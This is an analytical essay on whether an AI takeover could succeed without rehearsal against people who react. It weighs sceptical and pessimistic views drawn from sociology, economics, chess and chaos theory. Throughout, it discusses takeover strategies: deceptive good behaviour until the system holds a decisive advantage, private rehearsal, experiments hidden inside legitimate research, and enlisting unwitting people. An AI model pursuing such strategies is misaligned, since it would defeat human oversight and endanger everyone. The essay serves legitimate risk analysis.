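# Can an untested plan succeed against people who react? Physics, human institutions and AI takeover

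## What separates a planet from a bank run

Astronomers can predict an eclipse decades ahead, and publishing the date does not affect the Moon. Publishing a forecast that a bank will fail, however, can cause the failure. Depositors who read it may withdraw their money, and even a sound bank will fail if it loses enough deposits at once. Anyone who plans something large and new has to ask which of these situations they are in, because depositors, voters and soldiers may hear of the plan, or feel its first effects, and respond in ways the planner did not expect.

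The same question comes up in the debate about AI takeover, in which AI systems would gain control over humanity's future against human wishes. No such takeover has happened, so nobody can estimate the chance of success from past attempts. Some writers on AI risk hold that a sufficiently capable system could succeed on its first try, as engineers sometimes do with a new rocket. Others doubt this because people, unlike rockets, fight back. This disagreement rests on an older one in sociology, economics and philosophy about whether human affairs are predictable in the way orbits are.

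A *first attempt* is the first time someone carries out a whole plan under real conditions, even if they have tested its parts. The Moon landing of July 1969 was a first attempt, although an earlier crew had already flown the lander in orbit around the Moon. That earlier flight was a *rehearsal*, which is any trial of all or part of a plan that reveals errors before the real attempt. The flight did not change the Moon, so what the engineers learned from it still held in July.

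A *reactive environment* is one that contains agents who notice a plan, or its effects, and change what they do. Its *response map* is the rule that links each action or forecast that reaches people to how they will then behave. The Moon's map is trivial because the Moon does the same thing whatever astronomers announce. The map for a bank's depositors has one entry for silence, another for a rumour, and another for a rumour followed by a denial from the bank's president. A planner who had the complete map could look up the action with the best result, but the map is hard to get.

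### Forecasts that people hear about

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the American sociologist Robert Merton (1948) described a fictional bank that is flourishing in 1932 when a false rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Worried depositors queue to withdraw their money, and by the end of the next day the bank really is insolvent. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, meaning a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in a way that makes the belief true. He thought the pattern was peculiar to human affairs and contrasted it with predicting the return of Halley's comet, which does not change the comet's orbit.

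In a footnote Merton named the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", a forecast that changes behaviour in such a way that it fails to come true. He called it important and set it aside. For a takeover the footnote matters more than the parable. If defenders learned that an AI system was going to break into a particular data centre on a particular night, they would disconnect the data centre. (The self-fulfilling kind could work in the attacker's favour, since people who are convinced that resistance is hopeless may not resist.)

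Merton wrote of *public* definitions of a situation. The bank would have survived if the person who started the rumour had never told anyone. So a forecaster who keeps quiet can forecast people somewhat as an astronomer forecasts a comet. Keeping quiet helps a planner less, because carrying out a plan has effects that other people can see. Many of Millingville's depositors were presumably reacting to the queue and had never heard the original rumour. Secrecy delays the reaction, perhaps for long enough, but people can still react to what they see.

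People also change, more slowly, when experts study and label them. The philosopher Ian Hacking, who studied such cases for some twenty years, called this the looping effect and described the people under study as "moving targets". Hacking (2006), in *Kinds of People*, gave multiple personality as his easy example. Around 1970 a few sensational cases appeared and some psychiatrists began to make the diagnosis. Patients at first had the symptoms their doctors expected. Then the symptoms became more bizarre, the bizarre symptoms entered the standard description of the disorder, and therapists began eliciting more personalities. The first patients had two or three personalities, but within a decade the mean was 17. Hacking added that clinics, conferences, television talk shows and rival schools of psychiatry also contributed to the change.

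In earlier work Hacking had distinguished indifferent kinds, whose members do not respond to how they are classified, from interactive kinds, whose members do. On that distinction, planets are an indifferent kind and depositors an interactive one. By 2006 Hacking had abandoned it, rejecting both the idea that interactive kinds form a distinct class and the idea of natural kinds. Other philosophers have argued that feedback between classifier and classified also occurs outside human life. For example, doctors classify an infection and choose an antibiotic accordingly, and the bacteria evolve resistance to it without being aware of the classification. Merton's claim that the pattern is peculiar to human affairs therefore looks too strong. The planet and the bank run still differ in degree, and a planner needs to know how quickly the surroundings respond and through what channel.

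The looping effect also makes it harder to rely on a response map that is made only once. A map of depositors made before a bank run describes people who have never lived through one, and the experience may change how they respond.

### Two obstacles that secrecy does not remove

People would be hard to predict even if they never heard the forecasts about them. The best-known explanation comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's Nobel Memorial Prize lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974). Hayek borrowed the mathematician Warren Weaver's distinction between unorganized and organized complexity. A gas is an example of unorganized complexity, because averages over its enormous number of molecules are enough to predict its pressure. In a market, where complexity is organized, the outcome also depends on how the elements connect with one another, so averages cannot replace information about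 each one. Prices reflect what every participant happens to know, and no single observer can know all of it. Hayek cited the Spanish schoolmen of the sixteenth century, who held that only God knew the "mathematical price" of a thing.

Hayek argues that we can still make "pattern predictions", which forecast the general character of what will happen but not the particulars. His example is a ball game between players of roughly equal skill. We could probably predict the winner if we knew each player's state of attention and the condition of their hearts, lungs and muscles at every moment, but we cannot find these things out. However, someone who knows the rules can soon tell which game is being played and what sorts of move to expect.

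Hayek thought that modern computers could easily solve the equations if given the facts, but that ascertaining the facts was the real difficulty, and sometimes an insoluble one. A system that reasons a thousand times faster than an economist therefore gains little from its speed if the facts are missing. However, messages, purchase records and location data now contain some of the facts that no ministry could have gathered in 1974, and a machine could read a great many of them. Hayek thought that general patterns could be predicted but particular actions could not, so this data would help more with a plan that relies on most officials waiting for instructions than with one that relies on what a particular officer will do at a particular minute.

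Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, offered a more ambitious argument in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. It goes roughly like this:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore no such method can predict the future course of history.

Popper thought the second step was convincing in itself, because we cannot know today what we will only learn later. The essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* uses the internet as an example. Anyone who had a clear idea in 1957 of what the internet would be and how it would work would already have discovered it.

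The argument is weaker than it first appears. *Historical Laws*, a 1959 review of the book, quotes Popper as saying that knowledge influences history "strongly", but knowledge can strongly influence the whole course of events while much within it remains predictable. We can predict that most people will go to work on Monday without predicting next year's physics. Popper himself accepted something like this, and allowed that social scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions.

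A further gap in Popper's argument matters more here: the second step limits only what a predictor can know of its *own* future discoveries. Popper meant this limit to cover calculating machines as well as human scientists, but a predictor who already knows more than others may still foresee what they will discover. A good chess teacher, for example, can often tell what a pupil will work out next month, because the teacher worked it out years ago. So if an AI system knew much more than the people it was dealing with, Popper's argument would give those people less protection than they might hope. The argument would still apply to whatever the system had yet to learn, including anything its opponents discovered first.

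A planner who has few laws to work from will usually rely on trends. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, explained that this is risky because a forecast from a trend holds only while other conditions stay the same, and we can never be certain that we have listed all the conditions the trend depends on. A response map pieced together from past behaviour is a trend in this sense. It may be accurate for every situation people have met before and still fail in the first week of an event unlike any of them, which a takeover would surely be.

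### Plans that nobody can try twice

Engineers deal with this kind of ignorance by testing. In 1973 Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, argued that planners of social policy often cannot. They called social policy problems "wicked", in contrast to "tame" problems such as those in mathematics and chess. A wicked problem has no definitive formulation and no point at which the planner can say the work is finished. Its solutions are better or worse rather than right or wrong. Every solution is also a "one-shot operation", because each attempt changes the situation for the next. A city cannot build a motorway as a test and then undo its effects, because people will have moved house, businesses will have closed, and residents who fought the motorway will be prepared to fight another.

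This is too strong if taken literally, because governments run pilot schemes all the time, and a city can learn a good deal by closing one street to cars for a month. The defensible version is that trials on people leave traces, and that they leave more when the trial is larger or people mind it more, so closing one street for a month leaves few.

Chess is classed as a tame problem even though a chess player faces an opponent who responds to every move, so reaction alone doesn't make a problem wicked. Chess is tame because the rules fix which responses are possible, and because a player who loses can start again against an opponent who has no new moves available. Reaction does the most damage to a plan when the opponent can respond in ways nobody has listed and the planner can't try again. On the face of it, takeover seems to have both features.

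### Why a takeover would leave little room for practice

If an AI system tried to seize control of one company as practice for something larger, and people found out, they would learn that the system was willing to try and how it went about it. They could shut it down, restrict other systems like it, and watch for the same methods elsewhere. A second attempt would then face people who were already on guard. By contrast, a rocket engineer whose test vehicle explodes loses money and some months of work, but the laws of combustion stay the same for the next test.

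This is why many accounts of AI takeover have the system behave well until it can win in one attempt, or nearly so. It might still rehearse by simulating its opponents in private, or by learning persuasion from ordinary work for paying customers, and nobody would recognise either as a trial. It may also be able to correct mistakes in the early steps of its plan without anyone asking questions. But if these accounts are right, it cannot expect the same conditions after failing openly.

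AI safety researchers normally use a related phrase, the "first critical try", for the human side of the same moment. They tie it to the idea of a *decisive strategic advantage*, a position from which an agent or group of agents would succeed in taking over if it tried. Once an AI system is in that position, people depend on its not wanting to take over, and they cannot learn from being wrong about that. By definition, a system with this advantage would succeed, so the difficulty of first attempts is no evidence that it would fail. The difficulty does affect whether a system could gain the advantage without practice, and whether it could know that it had done so, since a system that could not tell would have a reason to wait.

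The first question is whether an AI takeover is more like an eclipse or a bank run. The answer may differ between parts of a plan, since getting a machine to work is a different problem from getting an official to obey. The second is whether, to the extent that a takeover is like a bank run, a system that models people far better than humans do could make up for being unable to rehearse. It would not have to predict everything people do, but before acting it would have to know how they would respond well enough to get through the steps where a mistake would give it away.

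## The view that reacting people would defeat an unrehearsed takeover

People who hold this view usually grant that AI systems will become far better than humans at many kinds of work. They doubt that this would help much with a takeover, because its success depends on what a great many people do over months or years. Their case combines three claims that writers often treat as one: people are too unpredictable for an elaborate plan to work, people respond once they notice a plan, and institutions are slow to hand over power.

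A system that predicted people well might still lose to them. A thief may know that a guard always locks the vault when the alarm sounds, and still be unable to get in. A system might also win despite predicting people badly if it had enough strength to spare, just as a sailor who cannot predict the weather a month ahead can cross an ocean in a ship strong enough for most storms. Slow institutions would protect people even from a system that predicted them perfectly, but only while the system needed permission.

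### Returns to planning far ahead

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman (2022) make the fullest case about unpredictability in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*. They accept for the sake of argument that someone will build AI systems far superior to humans in many fields, and that some will be able to plan over years. They distinguish short-term goals from long-term ones. Designing a bridge is a short-term goal in their sense, because engineers can judge the design on its own merits. Setting a company's strategy for the next decade is a long-term goal, because nobody can judge the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. Taking over the world would be an extreme long-term goal.

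Barak and Edelman illustrate their main idea with a sketch that does not plot real data. It shows how accurately an event can be predicted, and how much skill, computing power and data the best possible prediction takes, as the event moves further into the future. At first the required skill rises, because distant events take more work to predict. But beyond some horizon, even the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb, which takes only modest skill. Weather forecasting works like this. A large computer model is very useful for predicting tomorrow's weather, but for a day two months away the historical average does about as well. Barak and Edelman think the same happens in human affairs, and that large numbers of interacting people make prediction even harder because each of them is hard to predict.

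In one thought experiment, a company can use AI in two ways. An "AI adviser" simulates the effects of a decision and gives managers a reason they can check, such as that selling a product at a loss will gain market share. An "AI CEO" follows a strategy that has no short explanation and works only if everyone sticks to it. Barak and Edelman compare this strategy to a chess program's queen sacrifice, which can be fully justified only by the whole tree of possible moves and replies. Nobody could work out such a tree for a company, because its rivals and customers are not bound by the rules of a game. Barak and Edelman therefore expect AI engineers to have a large advantage over human engineers, but AI chief executives to have little or none over human ones.

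They also doubt that a system could easily learn long-term strategy by practice. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns from rewards. If the reward comes only after many steps, and any step can ruin the attempt, successes become too rare to learn from. With a 5% chance of ruin at each step, only about 0.6% of attempts survive 100 steps. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, could return to any position and try a different move, but nobody can return a government to an earlier state. Reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games when Barak and Edelman wrote. Developers have since used it widely to train systems for programming, though they can also reset and rerun programming tasks.

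*AI will change the world but won't take it over* drew a long discussion on the forum LessWrong, where it appeared with a note that its views were closer to Barak's than to Edelman's. In the comments, Vanessa Kosoy objected that the argument from chaos suits systems that settle into a stable pattern, as weather settles into a climate. She argued that wealth and technology have instead kept growing, and that an agent can accumulate them without predicting events in detail. Barak replied that the long-run trend is predictable, but that a fairly simple rule captures it and the rest is noise. His reply is good on forecasting but weaker on power, because a system that followed a simple rule like "get more money and more computers" faster than everyone else would still pull ahead.

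Another commenter pointed out that a system with no advantage in long plans would choose short ones, such as breaking into computer networks. Barak describes hacking as a fairly well-specified task, the kind he expects AI to do well. A takeover might then consist of many short steps, with the system checking the result of each before choosing the next. Barak and Edelman's argument is strong against a plan that fixes every move in advance but much weaker against this kind. The system would still have to succeed at every step that could expose it.

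### What the test scores of leaders show

Barak and Edelman use evidence from Sweden, where the army tested the cognitive ability of nearly all young men. Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues matched the scores of men born between 1951 and 1980 to their later occupations in *Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017). The table gives some of the average scores, with Barak and Edelman's conversion into standard deviations above the population mean.

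| Occupation | Average score (1 to 9) | Standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Medical doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |

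(Dal Bó and colleagues put members of parliament slightly higher, at 0.84, but the order of the occupations does not depend on the conversion.)

The chief executives of large firms earn three times as much as doctors but score lower. Barak and Edelman reason that if rapid information processing were the key to leading companies or countries, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of the distribution, about three standard deviations above the mean, but they do not. Science Norway's *The people who become CEOs aren’t necessarily the smartest in the company* reports a similar finding by the finance professor Samuli Knuepfer that chief executives of large firms score well above the average person but often have more than a hundred people under them who score higher on the qualities we associate with managers.

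The test could not have identified the top 0.1%. Its highest score, 9, covers everyone more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, or about 4% of the men tested. Barak and Edelman's observation still holds, because a group drawn entirely from the top 0.1% would average 9, while the chiefs of large firms average 6.7.

A bigger problem is that firms and voters choose leaders for several qualities at once. Army psychologists also interviewed recruits and gave them a separate leadership score for traits such as social maturity and emotional stability. Mayors, members of parliament and chief executives did well on it, while academic economists and political scientists scored among the lowest of the professions compared. People chosen for several qualities will be less extreme on each one than people chosen for that quality alone, even if each helps a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers,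 that success depended equally on sixteen unrelated traits and that firms picked the 0.1% of people with the highest total. Those people would average 3.37/√16, or about 0.84, standard deviations above the mean on each trait. That is almost exactly the figure for the chiefs of large Swedish firms, even though the example assumes that extra cognitive ability is as valuable at the top of the range as at the bottom.

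The table also shows that chief executives' scores rise with each step up in firm size. This fits poorly with the theory, because if returns to intelligence fall as more people become involved, the chiefs of large firms should not need higher scores than the chiefs of small ones. The pattern may only mean that better-paid jobs attract stronger candidates, but larger firms would then still be paying more for those candidates.

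Even a perfect study of Swedish executives would be little evidence about minds far outside the human range. Among couriers on foot, knowing the streets may matter more than running speed, but it doesn't follow that a van would be no faster. The scores are therefore modest evidence that human leaders need more than quick reasoning, and almost no evidence about what a much more capable system could do.

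### Steering a particular person

Heninger and Johnson (2023) start from physics instead of occupations. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, they ask which skills have a ceiling that no amount of intelligence can raise. Their fuller discussion, AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), compares three games. Almost anyone can play noughts and crosses perfectly. Humans play chess far below the best possible standard, so machines had room to overtake them. In pinball, neither a human nor a machine can plan the next shot once the ball has bounced more than a few times, because tiny differences in its path grow too quickly.

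Heninger and Johnson suspect that some human behaviour is chaotic, like pinball. Brain cells can behave chaotically, so even the most accurate copy of a brain that physics allows could stop matching the original in less than a second. This would rule out one kind of manipulation, in which a system tries thousands of sentences on a copy of someone and then says the one that worked to the real person. The system would have to rely on rules of thumb about people, as we do. We also predict others partly by imagining ourselves in their place, which is easier because our brains are similar, and the system might lack that advantage.

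The two researchers acknowledge that some brain activity is not chaotic, and that averages may be predictable even where it is. They suggest checking how well humans have managed to brainwash one another, but say they have not yet checked.

The argument is weakest where it infers that nobody can manipulate you from the fact that nobody can predict exactly what you will say. A fraudster doesn't need to know a victim's next sentence in advance, because he can listen and adjust. Heninger and Johnson make a similar point about the weather, which people can partly control by seeding clouds if they keep adjusting as conditions change. Their argument works best against a plan that depends on one person's exact response, with no chance for a second conversation, and less well against months of friendly contact.

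The AI Impacts discussion also rejects Barak and Edelman's conclusion. It argues that people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and that intelligence gives some advantage even where there is chaos. On this account, the gap between humans and a superintelligent system may be smaller than people expect, but there is no reason to think it is close to zero.

Barak and Edelman base their doubts about manipulation on everyday experience. Anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy, they write, knows how little greater intelligence helps. A commenter replied that people are still much better than other dogs at getting the bone, because they can distract the dog or offer it something it wants more. The reply seems right, and offering something is the more worrying method because it gives the target a reason to cooperate.

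The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor give the most testable statement of the sceptical view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction for persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They reason that both tasks have a high irreducible error (error that remains however good the forecaster or persuader is) and that trained humans are already near this limit.

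The prediction applies only to persuading people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that tests of persuasion usually ask people to give up little or nothing. In one study, participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, or to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do without prompting. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) is therefore some evidence against the prediction, but does not settle it unless the people persuaded acted against their interests. Narayanan and Kapoor also admit they are unsure how much allowance to make for well-known human weaknesses, such as poor calibration (giving probabilities that don't match how often things happen) and limited patience.

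If the prediction about persuasion is true, a takeover that needed many people to knowingly harm themselves would be harder, but a takeover might not need this. A contractor who sets up servers for a fee is acting in his own interest as he understands it, and so is an official who thinks the system will help her win a dispute with another department. The prediction leaves open how often a system could get what it needs from people who don't know what they are contributing to.

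### Winning over large groups

Moving a crowd or a country differs from persuading one person. Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler gained power largely because huge numbers of people followed them, and their personal presence, speeches and past successes did much to attract those followers. An AI system that communicates through text or video would lack some of these advantages. It could use a human front man, but it would then depend on his loyalty, and he might decide to take control himself. Bribes and threats are less reliable than loyalty, and authorities can freeze the accounts that pay for them. If the system held territory openly, other countries could blockade it. Even with a large state under his command, Vladimir Putin struggles to impose his will on neighbouring countries.

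Many takeover stories skip these practical difficulties, which bear on the claim that people respond, whether or not anyone can predict how. For example, a government can freeze an AI system's bank account without outthinking the system.

The comparison with famous conquerors is weaker than it seems, however, because some people have ruled through others, with no title and little public presence. Some of them lost their power when the official ruler stopped listening to them, and others did not. Sceptics also ask where an AI system would learn to manage people, given that humans need years of practice and many never become good at it. Part of the answer is ordinary commercial use, in which a chatbot can now talk with millions of people. But those conversations do not give it experience of leading a movement that the police are trying to break up.

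### Steps that only a trial can settle

Some parts of a takeover plan may be impossible to work out in advance, however fast the planner thinks. The planner may lack the relevant facts. For example, nobody can reliably guess a stranger's password on the first try from a record of their chats, because the record doesn't contain enough information. In other cases the calculation is too large. Physicists cannot solve the exact equations for most molecules, so they use approximations and check by experiment whether these are good enough. A plan to build a new weapon from proteins would probably depend on such approximations.

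Experiments take time, need equipment and sometimes fail, and each of these gives people a chance to notice. A sceptic therefore only has to show that an AI system cannot learn what it needs without people noticing.

Competition between AI systems could produce warnings too. If a system expects a stronger rival with different aims to appear next year, it may prefer a poor chance of success now to none later. If it tried and failed, people would be on guard before the stronger system tried anything. On this view, the outcome depends on whether defences improve faster than the AI systems do.

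This view is weakest on how people would respond to the warning. They might fix the specific flaw and build a more capable system anyway, because the last one did not succeed in taking over. Some experiments would also raise no suspicion. A laboratory that uses AI for drug research expects its system to request unusual proteins, and an experiment that also serves a hidden purpose looks the same as one that serves only the stated purpose.

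Sceptics sometimes add that any complex mind has flaws, and that an AI system's developers remove only those that affect its normal work. The chess champion Bobby Fischer believed wild conspiracy theories without playing chess any worse. An AI system might likewise be excellent at its job and badly mistaken about how to take over the world. The overlap between the two tasks weakens this argument. Companies want systems that can plan, manage large organisations, find security flaws and get people to cooperate, and a takeover would require all of these skills.

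### Opponents who also have AI

Barak and Edelman argue that an AI system attempting a takeover would face humans with powerful AI tools, not unaided humans, because people will have such tools by the time anyone builds a system capable of trying. They think the fair comparison is between a system with long-term goals and humans with AI assistants that pursue only short-term ones. To take over, the system would have to beat humans with those assistants, which is harder than being stronger than humanity is today. For instance, the assistants could help people prove that important software is secure, and a system that couldn't break in would gain little from its ability to plan further ahead.

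This seems to be the best part of their case, because it holds even if people turn out to be predictable. The defenders' tools add new responses, some of which did not exist when the planner made its response map.

This argument depends on the defenders' AI tools being trustworthy. If the same training methods give AI assistants goals their owners did not intend, some assistants might help the attacker, or do their work badly in ways nobody can check. People who already rely on AI to find intruders may have no independent way to discover that it has stopped doing so. Barak and Edelman answer that developers can build assistants for short, checkable tasks, or extract them from larger systems. Whether developers can extract them reliably is an open technical question.

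Barak and Edelman note that in the 1990s and 2000s, teams of humans and chess programs could beat programs playing alone. They add that major tournaments for such teams seem to have stopped after AlphaZero, presumably because the human had nothing left to add. If humans also had nothing to add to defence against a takeover, they would still have AI on their side, but they would have to let it make the decisions.

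### Institutions that hand over power slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on institutions than on the limits of prediction. They expect AI to spread through important work over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work around it. Organisations also require a system to work well in minor tasks before they trust it with major ones.

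They have good reasons to insist. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool had partly relied on doctors who had spotted the sepsis themselves. After a few failures like this, a hospital will not give the next system control over treatment just because it did well in tests.

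Such caution would stop a system that is unreliable or takes its instructions too literally, because the system would fail while the stakes were still low. But a system that behaved well until it had enough power would pass the same tests. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this and treat deception as an engineering problem that developers can tackle by examining a system's internal workings and using other AI systems to detect it. They may be right, but then the protection would come from successful engineering, and slow institutions would only give engineers more time.

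Some routes to power also do not require an institution's approval. A system that steals passwords can use them without a hospital board or a ministry first deciding that it is reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics, so their case for slow adoption does not cover the armed forces.

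## The view that a sufficiently capable planner would succeed anyway

Writers who expect an AI takeover to succeed can accept that nobody will ever predict human affairs in detail, because they think a system could win without such predictions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the best-known case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they consider it an "easy call" that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. According to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6*, that chapter, titled "We'd Lose", discusses questions including how an AI could beat humanity in a fight and how it could threaten anyone while stuck inside a computer.

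### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on the book's website, they point out that you could easily predict that Stockfish would beat you, but you could not predict its moves unless you were at least as good at chess as it is. They think that as AI systems acting in the real world become more capable, it likewise becomes harder to predict what they will do but easier to predict that they will achieve their goals.

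The rules of chess are fully known and the result follows from the moves, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the rules have so many consequences that nobody, including Stockfish, can work them all out. A stronger player can work out more of them than you can, so if Stockfish makes a move that looks like a blunder, you have probably missed something about the position.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, explains in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the book separates hard predictions about the path from easy predictions about the endpoint. One of its examples is an ice cube, whose molecules nobody can trace but which anyone can say will melt. However, we can predict melting from averages over molecules that have no aims, while we predict Stockfish's win from what we believe about its aim and its skill. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky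 set out an early version of the idea, noted that gravity never makes water flow uphill a little in order to flow downhill a lot later. A chess player does something like this whenever she gives up a piece to win the game, and a takeover would be much more like chess than like melting ice.

Stockfish can win without playing perfectly, because it only has to play better than its opponent. A Mars lander has to meet a fixed requirement, and nobody else's mistake can rescue a bad design. This difference helps resolve an apparent inconsistency in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They compare keeping control of a superintelligence to a space mission that must work the first time, and they expect people to fail at it, yet they expect the AI's own first attempt to succeed. The best answer is that people would have to meet a fixed requirement, getting the system's aims right, while the system would only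 have to outmaneuver people.

But it is easy to predict that Stockfish will beat a human because it has played so many games. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* gives its Elo rating, which is calculated from past results, as 3700, against a human record of 2882. A lead of *d* Elo points corresponds to odds of 10^(*d*/400) to 1, so Stockfish's 818-point lead means odds of roughly 110 to 1. Nobody can calculate such a rating for takeovers. The same essay argues that Stockfish beats us even though it does not understand every position better than every human. This is a reason not to take much comfort from the odd mistakes AI systems still make.

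Whether a stronger player can overcome a loss of pieces also depends on the starting position. For *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, an amateur with a rating of about 1100, played the chess engine Stockfish with some of its pieces removed. After winning easily with a larger head start, he removed only two bishops and won two games out of four. One reader had put his chance of winning such a game at 0.2%. He then removed a rook instead, which by the usual count is worth only one point less than two bishops, and lost about 20 games in a row before he drew one. He explained that a rook sits in the corner and does little until late in the game, so in the opening he was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms.

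In a takeover, people would start with an enormous advantage in material, since they own the power stations, the armies and the computers, but an asset they cannot use early may be worth little, like the rook. But the same reader pointed out that Stockfish had never trained on positions with pieces missing from the start, while titotal could think up a strategy for them. A system attempting a takeover would also face a position it had never trained on. The developers of Leela, another chess program, have worked on making it play better with pieces missing, but they can have it play as many such games as they like.

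In *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, a forum discussion of the experiment, one commenter argued that the real world is so uncertain that greater intelligence might help only on average, over a very long time, and might not decide a single contest. Another replied that a clever side with few resources would look for allies and more resources before starting the fight. The reply seems right, and chess players can't do the same because they can't recruit extra pieces before the game. But this preparation would also make the takeover longer and involve more people who might reveal the plan.

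Critics of the book say that it leaves this part unproven. The Lawfare review lists whether a misaligned AI (one with aims its developers did not intend) would succeed in overthrowing humanity as one of three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) objects to the lack of empirical evidence. A defender can reply that nobody can have direct evidence about something that has never happened, and that an argument from premises can still be good. That is true, but the argument then depends heavily on what "sufficiently capable" means. If it just means capable enough to win, the claim is true by definition and uninformative. *The Problem*, an essay from Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, is more definite and predicts that AI will substantially surpass people in economic, scientific and military ability. That leaves open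 whether such ability would bring success against people who react, and there are five further arguments that it would.

### Would the same argument rule out human plans?

The simplest argument from chaos (the growth of small uncertainties at an exponential rate) goes like this:

1. To make a plan work, a planner must predict the things it depends on.
2. Many of those things are chaotic, so nobody can predict them for long.
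3. Therefore planners can achieve only a limited amount, and no AI system could take over the world.

Nothing in the premises is specific to AI. If they were enough to rule out a takeover, they would also rule out most of what people have done, such as eradicating smallpox or putting men on the Moon. People did these things, so something in the argument must be wrong.

Sceptics would find it hard to show that humans have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world, leaving only noise for a machine to find. They would have to allow for the discoveries that people will go on making, which most sceptics expect to be large, and rule out every way of getting around the chaotic parts. Without such an argument, there is no particular reason to think that almost no regularities are left.

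This refutes the simple argument but not the one that better sceptics make. Barak and Edelman claim only that extra skill helps less and less as the plan gets longer, not that planning is impossible. Weather forecasting shows how both sides could be right. Heninger and Johnson note that forecasts have improved along a roughly straight line, and guess that this is because computing power has grown exponentially while each further day ahead is exponentially harder to predict. Forecasters therefore had plenty of regularity left to find, but finding it extended their forecasts by only a few days.

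Even if much remains to be discovered, the discoveries may not be the kind a takeover needs. A system might learn to forecast shortages or elections much better than we can and still not know whether a particular colonel will obey an order. The human successes are also poor evidence that unrehearsed plans work. The smallpox campaign began with mass vaccination and, after experience in the field, moved towards finding each outbreak and vaccinating the people around it. Such successes show that planners can succeed in an unpredictable world when they can learn as they go, which a takeover might not allow.

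### Plans that avoid the unpredictable parts

Each time a pinball hits a disc, the uncertainty about its position grows about fivefold. If you knew the ball's position to within the width of an atom, after twelve bounces you would be wrong by about 2.4 centimetres, which is nearly the width of the ball. Good players therefore keep the ball away from the discs. *You can't predict a game of pinball* presents this as a response to a limit on skill, but a commenter replied that control usually works this way, and that only a fool gets into a position where he must perform like a genius.

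A very capable system asked for a plan would presumably give one without steps that required impossible predictions. AI Impacts describes a kind of takeover story that chaos makes ridiculous because it depends on such steps. An AI confined to a box says something that changes its listener's tone of voice in their next conversation, and this starts a chain of events that no human could follow and that ends with deadly factories. No intelligence could predict that chain, so a good planner would never choose the plan. Engineers already avoid relying on impossible predictions. The designers of the nuclear bomb didn't need to know where each atom would be after the explosion, which nobody could calculate.

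In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a planner that cannot tell which of ten theories is true can sometimes skip the test by building a device that works under all ten. Their example is GPS satellites, which engineers programmed with two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory of relativity and one that did not.

A pinball player can keep the ball away from the discs, but a system trying to take control from people cannot avoid them altogether, and their reactions are the unpredictable part of its plan. It could involve as few people as possible and rely on machines or weapons, whose behaviour depends on physics. This may be why so many takeover stories include some new technology. The plan would then be more like building a rocket, but the system would still need people to supply materials and ask no questions during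 the construction.

Preparing for ten possible responses also takes more work than preparing for one, and leaves more for an investigator to find. It only helps if the real response is among the ten. The GPS engineers knew that one of their two clocks would be right or nearly right, but someone planning against a whole society has no list of responses that is sure to include the real one.

### Control in place of prediction

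A remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann runs: "What we cannot predict, we shall control." The standard illustration is a pendulum. Nobody can balance an ordinary one upside down for long by placing it carefully, because the slightest error grows until it falls. But if a motor shakes the pivot up and down fast enough, the pendulum will stay upright, and will return there after a small push. For a simple pendulum of length *l*, with gravity *g*, this happens roughly when

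*aω* > √(2*gl*)

where *a* is how far the pivot moves each way and *ω* is the angular frequency of the shaking. A pendulum 10 centimetres long on a pivot that moves 1 centimetre each way needs about 22 shakes a second. The same trick works, with faster shaking, on a double pendulum, which is chaotic when left to swing freely. The motor needs no information about where the pendulum is.

Governments can make people's behavior easier to predict by restricting it. The police can't predict where everyone in a city will be at midnight, but if they enforce a curfew, most people will be at home. An AI system with enough control over people's surroundings would have less need to predict what they would do.

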